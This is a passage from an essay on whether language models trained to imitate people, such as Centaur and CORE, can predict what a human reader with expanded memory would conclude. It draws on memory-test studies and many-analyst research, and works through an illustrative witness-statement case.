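Binz's team has defended Centaur mainly by testing it on more experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of data from about 208,000 people. On experiments outside Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This small to moderate improvement is evidence that Centaur learned something general about how people choose. The 2024 paper also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing a decision task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain scans.

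All of this evidence concerns tasks that ordinary people can do, so it can't show how Centaur extends human behaviour beyond them. Psych-201 also found that telling language models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to how well they predicted that individual. This is a problem because J_m(x) is about a given person, and an imitator of people in general might weigh the evidence about the fire in a way that this person never would.

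Other critics argue that Centaur doesn't model thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could probably fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's context window has no limit comparable to the three or four items people retain, and that earlier material neither decays nor interferes with later material.

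Musslick (2025) also finds that Centaur isn't yet a reliable simulator of participants, but points out that a simulator doesn't need to work the way people do. AlphaFold, an AI system, usefully predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. That is a fair point when we can check the predictions. Nobody can check a prediction of what the reader would conclude with room for 400 statements, so the main reason to trust it would be that the system reasons as the reader does. In the *Science* story, Bowers compares Centaur and the human mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time but work very differently. Studying the digital clock wouldn't show how the analogue one would run with a heavier pendulum.

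### Whether imitators use the evidence

An imitator could also predict the reader's verdicts without considering the evidence. If the reader has believed the last nine accounts, "credible" is a good guess for the tenth, whatever the witnesses say. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the prompt contained no task, and did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

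Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this explanation on 14 smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but kept the earlier choices. This destroyed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so these models, at least, were using the content of the experiments. The two findings are compatible if patterns in earlier choices are enough to beat a specialised model but not to match an imitator's best performance.

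Oh and Gobet also found that models that imitate people almost equally well on familiar experiments can differ widely on new ones. They compared eight of their models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, by the average probability each assigned to a person's actual choice. This ranged only from 58% to 60% for new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, but from 36% to 45% for 18 experiments outside that collection. The larger models were clearly better on the new experiments, but there would have been little reason to prefer them based on the familiar ones alone.

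People could still do the tasks in these new experiments, so Oh and Gobet could collect the right answers and find out which models extended the data well. The models might disagree just as widely when predicting what a reader with a much larger memory would conclude, and there would be no such answers to compare them with.

### An imitator that forgets

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, published in October 2026, Binz and Schulz (2026), two members of the Centaur team, described CORE, an imitator whose memory is very different from Centaur's. They built it from a few principles that psychologists had already proposed, including forgetting. It has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur.

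CORE reads the transcript of an experiment as a series of speech sounds and stores associations in a grid of numbers, H. At each step it updates the grid by the rule

H_t = H_(t−1) diag(α_t) + diag(β_t) v_t k_tᵀ.

The first term is what remains of the old memory after CORE multiplies each feature by a forgetting factor α_t between 0 and 1. The second term adds a new association, with strength β_t, between a content v_t and a label k_t that CORE uses to find the memory later. The content is the difference between the new input and what the memory predicted, so CORE mostly stores what it failed to predict. CORE calculates the forgetting factors from the current input, so it can forget faster in some contexts than in others. For example, its memories tended to last longer as a game went on and to fade quickly when a new game began.

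Binz and Schulz trained CORE on choices from 137 experiments and tested it on new participants. CORE assigned an average probability of 64% to the choices people made, compared with 52% for Centaur. This comparison favours CORE because Centaur was trained on an earlier collection that lacked some of these experiments. A transformer of similar design trained on the same data as CORE is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 58%.

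CORE and Centaur both predict human choices fairly well, but they would treat the witness statements very differently. In CORE's fourth layer, where memories lasted longest, a typical association faded to 37% of its strength after 43 speech sounds, or perhaps ten words. At that rate, the remark about the neighbour would be gone long before the end of statement 212, though some associations last much longer. In Centaur, the remark would not fade while it remained in the context window. Participants in the experiments had to answer by pressing lettered buttons, so the experiments couldn't show whether CORE has a human digit span.

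Binz and Schulz also tested a version of CORE that doesn't forget, and its average was slightly lower, at 63% rather than 64%. When they simulated whole experiments, the normal version reproduced 50 of 67 known effects in human behaviour, and the version without forgetting reproduced 42. Most of the effects it lost depended on responding to the current trial or context, such as taking more or fewer risks depending on the options. Forgetting therefore helps to keep old information from crowding out new information in CORE. Removing it changes how the model chooses as well as how much it remembers.

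### Ten memory tests

Centaur learned from people's choices, but most language models learn mainly from people's writing. The nine such models that Wang and colleagues compared with people on digit span also did almost perfectly on nine other memory tests, including keeping track of who lives in which city as people move, retelling a short story, and remembering routes on a map.

Wang and colleagues calculated the similarity between models and people by measuring how far the models' scores would have to shift to match the distribution of human scores, then subtracting this distance from 1. On a scale from 0 to 20 digits, a model that always scores 20 is 13.12 digits from the human average of 6.88. Dividing by 20 gives a distance of about 0.66 and a similarity of about 0.34.

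Asking the models to act as human participants made no difference on digit span, but reminding them that people have limited memories and make mistakes made a few of them more human-like, one by as much as 0.55. On the task about cities, both requests made GPT-5.4 less human-like. Examples worked better, but only when they came from the same task. GPT-5.4's digit-span results became more human-like when it was given five people's complete digit-span results, but results from a word-recognition test had almost no effect on them. It seems to have learned how people score on a particular test, but not that their limited memory affects their scores on both.

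Wang and colleagues then limited what the models could retain by having each one read the material, write notes under at most four headings, and answer using only the notes. This raised similarity by up to 0.61 on digit span. On questions about a factual passage, similarity rose by 0.29 for one small model but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.6. The rule limited the number of notes but not how much each could contain, so it might have little effect on a model that can summarise most of a passage in four notes.

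Even when the models' scores became similar to people's, the models often forgot different things. After a person recalled one digit wrongly, the next was also wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 56% for models reminded of human limits and 94% for models limited to four notes. The reminded models often got one or two digits wrong in the middle of an otherwise perfect list, while the models with notes often left off the end. Two readers of the witness statements who each forgot a different half of the file could easily disagree about the fire.

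Other tests compare remembering digits in order with reversing them. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) give average human spans of seven digits forwards and five backwards. Most of the models they tested could repeat more than 50 digits forwards but only 11 to 20 backwards. If reversing digits reduced a model's span by the same proportion as a human's, a forward span of 50 would go with a backward span of about 36. Nobody knows whether that proportion would hold in a person with a larger memory, so the models' low backward spans are only weak evidence that they remember differently from people.

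*CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people. The models did better at repeating nine digits, with 75% accuracy against 33%, but worse at reversing three, with 61% against 96%. The second result is harder to explain by a larger memory, which shouldn't make anyone worse at reversing three digits. However, the models' scores are averages over models of varying ability, and all nine models that Wang and colleagues tested reversed digits almost perfectly.

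### Predicting text too well

People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so researchers can test a language model as a model of human readers by checking how well its word probabilities explain the time people spend on each word. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

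For years, models that predicted text better also fit human reading times better. Oh and Linzen describe studies from about 2022 onwards that found the reverse. When they compared many models on the same reading data, the fit first rose as the models' predictions improved, and then fell. The later models predicted many words much better than human readers did.

Oh and Linzen give two reasons why language models predict words better than people do. The first is knowledge held in long-term memory. A good model gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't expect it. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. The second is near-perfect short-term memory. When a passage repeats an earlier one, models give its words a probability close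 to 1, but people don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Models' predictions also don't explain how much people slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt".

It is hard to say how much each reason contributes. Models trained on less text fit reading times better, but less training changes many things about a model besides its knowledge of facts. Experiments that directly limit a model's access to earlier words are better evidence about short-term memory. Some of these improved the fit, and at least one made it worse. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were still getting better at predicting people's choices in experiments, at least before companies trained them to be helpful assistants. So a model can get better at predicting people's choices even as its word predictions become a worse fit to their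 reading times.

A system that imitates human writing might also acquire a memory that exceeds a human's, because writers can look things up instead of keeping everything in mind. A novelist with fifty characters can check a name in an earlier chapter, and a lawyer can write a summary with the file open. A model that has to predict their next word in a single pass does better if it retains everything they could have looked up.

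### What would show that an imitator answers as the enlarged reader would

A language model trained to imitate people never had a person's memory limits, and it may have learned to produce similar answers in a different way. It may therefore differ from the enlarged reader, even though it combines human-like output with a memory beyond human span. Its conclusion about the fire might still match J_m(x), but its success on short files is weak evidence of that.

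Reducing the imitator's memory could provide better evidence. If the imitator were equivalent to the reader with extra memory, then removing the extra memory should make it behave like the reader, including making the reader's characteristic mistakes. Wang and colleagues' four notes were a rough test of this, and the models made different mistakes from the participants. The test was not decisive, because four written notes may be a poor substitute for human working memory, and nobody had trained those models to imitate the participants. Passing would not be decisive either, because an imitator that behaves like the reader at a capacity of four could be using either A's method or B's.

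A better test would use a case where the effect of adding memory can be checked. Experimenters could train an imitator on verdicts the reader gave while remembering a phone number, which might leave room for only two chunks of the file. They could then increase the imitator's memory and see whether it predicted the verdicts the same reader gave when not remembering a number. None of the studies described here did this.

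If an imitator passed for many kinds of question, we would have some reason to trust it slightly beyond the human range. That reason would weaken farther beyond that range, because the reader might switch to a new strategy at a capacity nobody had tested.

Researchers could also look inside the system to see whether it handles 400 statements by the same steps it uses for four. He and Wu could prove this about their string-reversing system because they had designed its memory to be replaceable. Nobody designed a language model's way of judging testimony, so researchers would first have to discover its steps. They would then need evidence that the reader uses the same ones, which is the problem Readers A and B illustrate.

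None of this is necessary for deciding whether the statements are consistent. If a model lists the three statements about the van, the alarm and the power cut, a reader can confirm that they contradict each other, whether or not the reader would have found them the same way. If the model reports no contradiction, it can give an order of events that fits every statement, and the reader can check the statements against it one at a time.

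### Surpassing the people it imitates

An imitator can be more useful than the person it learned from without being a model of that person with more memory. One reason is that people make random mistakes. Suppose the reader has to decide, for each of the 400 statements, whether the witness claims to have seen the van in person. If the reader has a 90% chance of being right on each statement, with errors occurring at random, they will get 40 wrong on average. An imitator that has learned the reader's probabilities perfectly and always gives the reader's most likely answer will get none wrong.

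The same imitator would make about 40 mistakes if it sampled its answers from those probabilities, as Binz and Schulz had CORE do when they simulated participants. So the engineer can decide after training whether to reproduce the reader's slips or remove them. Removing them seems faithful to the reader, who would presumably agree with the corrections. But doing so leaves the mistakes the reader makes regularly and, like a larger memory, could make a prejudice against dock workers more consistent.

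An imitator with a large memory can also find things the reader has forgotten. When the reader reaches the thirtieth report of the van, the imitator could point out the remark in statement 212 and list the witnesses who knew the neighbour. The reader can then look up each statement and decide how much it matters, so this help is valuable whether or not J_m(x) has a definite value.

Letting the system decide whether the account is credible is riskier. It might extend the reader's habits in a way that no sensible person would, which is the problem Christiano's *Learning the prior* tries to solve. An engineer could test the system on old cases where the truth came out later. If it was right more often than the reader, its accuracy would be a good reason to use it, but a system that had never imitated anyone could be just as accurate.

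Exceeding human memory sometimes defeats the purpose of imitating people. Wang and colleagues wanted simulated students to help train AI tutors, and a simulated student that remembered everything would lead a tutor to overestimate what real students remember. They had 100 people read fictional biographies written in several versions, and tested whether models could predict which of two texts people would remember better. The best model was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did best when limited to four notes. A simulated student should imitate a person's actual performance, including the lapses.

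There is no such record for the penalty, so it isn't clear what surpassing the reader would mean. The most likely answer still removes some noise, such as harsher sentences on days when the reader is tired. But if the system recommends six years where the reader would have said two, its larger memory might have let it take proper account of the watchman's injuries, or its training might have given it different values. The reader's past sentences can't show which, because the reader could hold only about four chunks in working memory when passing them.

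## Testing whether reasonable specifications agree

An engineer who wants a model to imitate the enlarged reader's verdict on the 400 statements can't observe that verdict. But the engineer can approximate the reader in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

### How to run the test

The engineer first writes specifications that differ in ways such as how much memory the reader gains and how they gain it. It is best to do this before seeing any verdicts, because people can easily find a reason to call a specification unreasonable when they dislike its verdict.

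The list should also include more than the engineer's own preferences, because experts can disagree even about what to read first. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's emotions would bias them. Excluding either order would be hard to justify.

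Each specification then needs a stand-in, something real people can do that resembles it.

| Stand-in | What it resembles | What it fails to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with notes and a search tool | Instant lookup of any statement | Having everything in mind at once, since readers find only what they think to look for |
| Readers given the statements in different orders | An enlarged reader who could meet the evidence in any order | A memory in which early statements stay as clear as late ones |
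| Teams who divide the file | Larger chunks, since each member condenses many statements into one report | One mind comparing all the details |
| One reader who gets more aids in stages | Memory that grows, to see whether the verdict settles | A fresh judgement at each stage |

Notes may influence the verdict as well as preserve the evidence. *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* reports that the odds of a juror reaching a guilty verdict roughly doubled with each extra piece of incriminating evidence they recalled, and roughly halved with each extra piece of non-incriminating evidence. Jurors may have remembered more incriminating evidence because they already believed the defendant was guilty. But if recall affected the verdicts, a reader's conclusion could depend on what they happened to write down.

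Adding aids in stages has a different problem, because a reader who has already called the account credible may stick to that view when they get a search tool. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which students who first gave a tentative verdict of innocent tended to acquit at the end.

The reader can read the file for the first time only once, so the engineer has to use other people for most of the test, and may mistake differences between people for differences between specifications. Running each specification several times helps. If n runs include n_v that give verdict v, the proportion of pairs of runs that agree is

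Σ n_v(n_v − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum covers all the verdicts. If pairs with the same specification agree no more often than pairs with different ones, there is little reason to blame the specifications for the disagreement.

The engineer should report the share of runs that gave each verdict and how the runs on the two sides differ. Each share depends on which specifications the engineer tried, so it is not the probability that the enlarged reader would give that verdict. Adding ten slightly different ways of taking notes could raise a verdict's share without adding much information. Strictly, one dissenting specification makes J_m(x) indeterminate, but one dissenting run doesn't prove that a specification dissents, because real people make slips that aren't part of any specification.

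### How far people agree when they have the same evidence

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The results were odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds for players with dark skin, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' analyses included 21 different combinations of other factors.

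That was only one question, and it may have been unusually difficult. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test each claim on the original data. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

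All the analysts confirmed the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. The number rises to 39 if agreement among more than 80% of the analysts is enough, and to 80 if more than half is enough. An engineer who says that "the specifications agree" therefore has to state how much agreement that means.

Incompetence doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, since analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to confirm the original results. Agreement depended more on the type of study. All the analysts agreed on nearly half of the conclusions from experiments, but on less than a third of those from observational studies, where researchers probably have more choices to make.

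These studies may overstate how much different enlarged versions of one reader would disagree, since the analysts were different people with different training. But the analysts in the 2026 study also had the original paper, which may have made their choices more similar.

### The order of the evidence

If a reader gave each piece of evidence a fixed weight and combined the weights by Bayes' theorem, the order of the evidence wouldn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. But people's judgements often do depend on order. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites research in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first.

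The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered an explanation in 1992. In their model, people adjust their belief after each piece of evidence by an amount that depends on how far the belief can still move. In a simple version, evidence of strength a for the account raises a belief S by a(1 − S), and evidence of strength b against it lowers the belief by bS.

Suppose the reader starts at 0.5 and both strengths, a and b, are 0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If it comes second, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later evidence has more influence, and the two results differ by a × b, or 0.25. Two favourable pieces of evidence lead to the same belief in either order, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt.

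*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that fit this model. Later evidence counted for more when the evidence conflicted, and this effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training did not eliminate the effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected later evidence to have more influence in any complex case, even when people give only one verdict at the end, because keeping all the evidence in mind is hard and people would adjust their belief as they went along. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with a criminal case that had four pieces of evidence on each side. People who gave a judgement after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average if the prosecution's evidence came last, and 48% if the defence's did. Among people who gave a judgement only after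 each side's full set of four, the order made no significant difference.

So the result of the test may depend on when the engineer asks for a verdict. A person can probably make one story out of eight pieces of evidence but would struggle to do so with 400 statements, so an ordinary reader may have to adjust their belief while reading. If ordinary readers disagree because they read the file in different orders, the underlying cause may be the memory limit that the extra memory would remove.

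### Simulations of reflection

On questions of value, different routes might lead to different verdicts even without a memory limit. Many philosophers recommend adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this method into a computer model. A simulated person has a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, and gives each combination the score

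Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of the original commitments are kept. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The simulated person finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

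A person with unlimited working memory can consider every relevant sentence at once. When Beisbart and colleagues started the process from 500 random sets of commitments, it reached a state with the highest possible score 95% of the time. When they varied the weights at random instead, it did so 88% of the time.

Several states can tie for the highest score, so this result doesn't mean that 95% of routes led to the same place. In one example, the person begins with five commitments. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, while a rival principle implies a different set of three and also contradicts a fourth. The two principles lead to equally good equilibria, and the model picks one at random. The reader's conflict between leniency and severity could be a tie of this kind.

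Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated people who consider one case at a time. Each person's rule consists of a typical case and a tolerance for cases that differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either part of the rule. Groups of ten people who began with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even people with the same starting rule and the same intuitions often reached different equilibria, because small differences in how they handled conflicts accumulated. Considering the cases in different orders increased the divergence. People converged well only when they shared nearly everything, including the order of cases.

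The model may exaggerate this path-dependence, because its simulated people never change their minds about a case they have classified, whereas a reader who still had every earlier case in mind could. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model. They couldn't say which version worked best in general, because the results depended too much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. These simulations are good evidence that people can follow the same method perfectly and still reach different conclusions, but they don't show how often real readers would.

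### The three questions about the fire

Suppose an engineer makes 20 runs, five with each stand-in, using people who resemble the reader. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Question | First answers | Answers after the engineer shares what some runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements consistent? | 15 say no, 5 say yes | 20 say no |
| Is the account credible? | 11 say no, 9 say yes | 12 say no, 8 say yes |
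| What penalty does the culprit deserve? | Two to six years | Three to five years |

On consistency, five runs miss the contradiction among the three statements about the van, the alarm and the power cut. When the engineer shows them those statements, all five change their answer. The runs first disagreed because of an oversight, and anyone can check the correction.

On credibility, all ten runs with notes or teams list the people who knew the neighbour, and nine reject the account. None of the other ten runs makes a list, and eight accept the account. When the engineer gives them the list, six of the eight switch to rejecting it, bringing the total that reject it to 17 of the 20 runs.

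The list draws attention to only one side of the question, so the engineer gives every run a second list, of the witnesses who mention the broken tail light. Five of the runs that didn't make their own list now decide to believe the account, which leaves 12 against it and 8 for it. The runs with notes or teams still mostly reject the account, while most of the others now believe it. Two runs from the same half of the test agree 67% of the time, and two from different halves only 34%. Overall, two runs agree 49% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. How people worked through the file seems to affect how much weight they give the tail light, even when they all have both lists.

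People who read about the watchman's injuries last choose longer sentences than people who read about the unpaid wages last, which is an example of what Yudkowsky called spread. The engineer then gives everyone a page that describes both. With the page, the sentence is three years in six runs, four years in eight and five years in six. If agreement means being within six months of four years, 40% of the runs agree, and if it means being within a year, all of them do. The page may have caused some of the agreement, since the engineer had to decide how much space to give the wages and the injuries. Nothing in the file would prove to someone who chose five years that they had made a mistake.

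### When agreement is misleading

All 20 runs could agree and still be wrong about the enlarged reader. Everyone involved has an ordinary memory, so they might all miss an idea that requires thinking about fifty statements together. They might also share a prejudice against dock workers.

*Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that estimates from many analysts are not independent when they come from the same data. As a rough guide, n verdicts with an average correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, 20 verdicts are worth about two independent ones.

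The engineer might also try too few specifications. If one in ten reasonable specifications would give a different verdict, five chosen at random would all agree 59% of the time. The engineer would need 29 to bring the chance of missing the disagreement below 5%. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), several AI analysts looked for choices that could change the findings of published research. Of the 55 findings they identified as affected, 41 were identified by only one analyst. Most of the claims that Aczel and colleagues studied had only five analysts, and adding more could have reduced the number of unanimous claims but not increased it.

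Using more people takes a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that an earlier study of 164 finance research teams took about 27 person-years. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend that researchers without the resources for this list every defensible analysis and run them all. That is practical for statistics, but nobody can list every defensible way to judge a witness.

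*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes another cheap method, which is to give the same data and hypothesis to many AI analysts that use different language models and instructions. An engineer could do this with the witness statements. But models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, and the engineer would first have to show that the models' judgments of evidence match this reader's.

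### When disagreement is misleading

A run might give a different verdict because someone misread a date or lost a page of notes. The engineer can look for such errors, but should check the runs in the majority as carefully as the others. Otherwise the corrections will all favour the majority.

Some apparent disagreements disappear when experts examine them. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, experts examined five cases flagged by one of the AI systems. In two, a different analysis seemed to change the conclusion, but the experts thought it was probably less defensible than the original. The other three only slightly qualified the original conclusions. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, which covers ten published papers, gives a reason not to dismiss dissent too quickly, because an independent check rated the analysis that overturned a conclusion as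 valid in every case.

Repeating the test on other files would help separate errors from real differences. Aczel and colleagues similarly suggest that when two analyses disagree about a scientific claim, researchers can check whether they disagree again on new data. Carelessness would be an unlikely explanation if readers with notes were more suspicious of matching reports in file after file, but a likely one if the dissenters used a different stand-in each time.

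### What to do if they still disagree

If the split over the tail light remains after these checks, the engineer could narrow the specification and defend the choice. They might, for example, give the reader more slots only while the reader works on the file, and hold the reader's standards of evidence fixed because the aim is to find out what those standards imply. That reason is legitimate because it doesn't depend on which verdict results. But none of the four stand-ins closely resembles a reader with more slots, so the engineer would have a clearer target but little evidence about what such a reader would conclude.

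Accepting a range avoids this problem. The system could report that the runs split 12 to 8 over the tail light and leave the decision to a person. It should not turn this into a 60% probability that the account is false, because the split depends on which stand-ins the engineer chose. For the penalty, the system could recommend three to five years and leave the choice within that range to a separate rule, such as giving the culprit the benefit of the doubt and choosing three.

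The engineer could also use a different target. To judge credibility, they could train the system on old cases where the truth came out later. For the penalty, they could use sentences agreed by a panel of judges who had discussed each case. They would then have to defend the choice of judges and the rules for discussion, and could no longer say that the system gives the conclusions this reader would reach. But they could observe the panel's decisions and use them as training examples.
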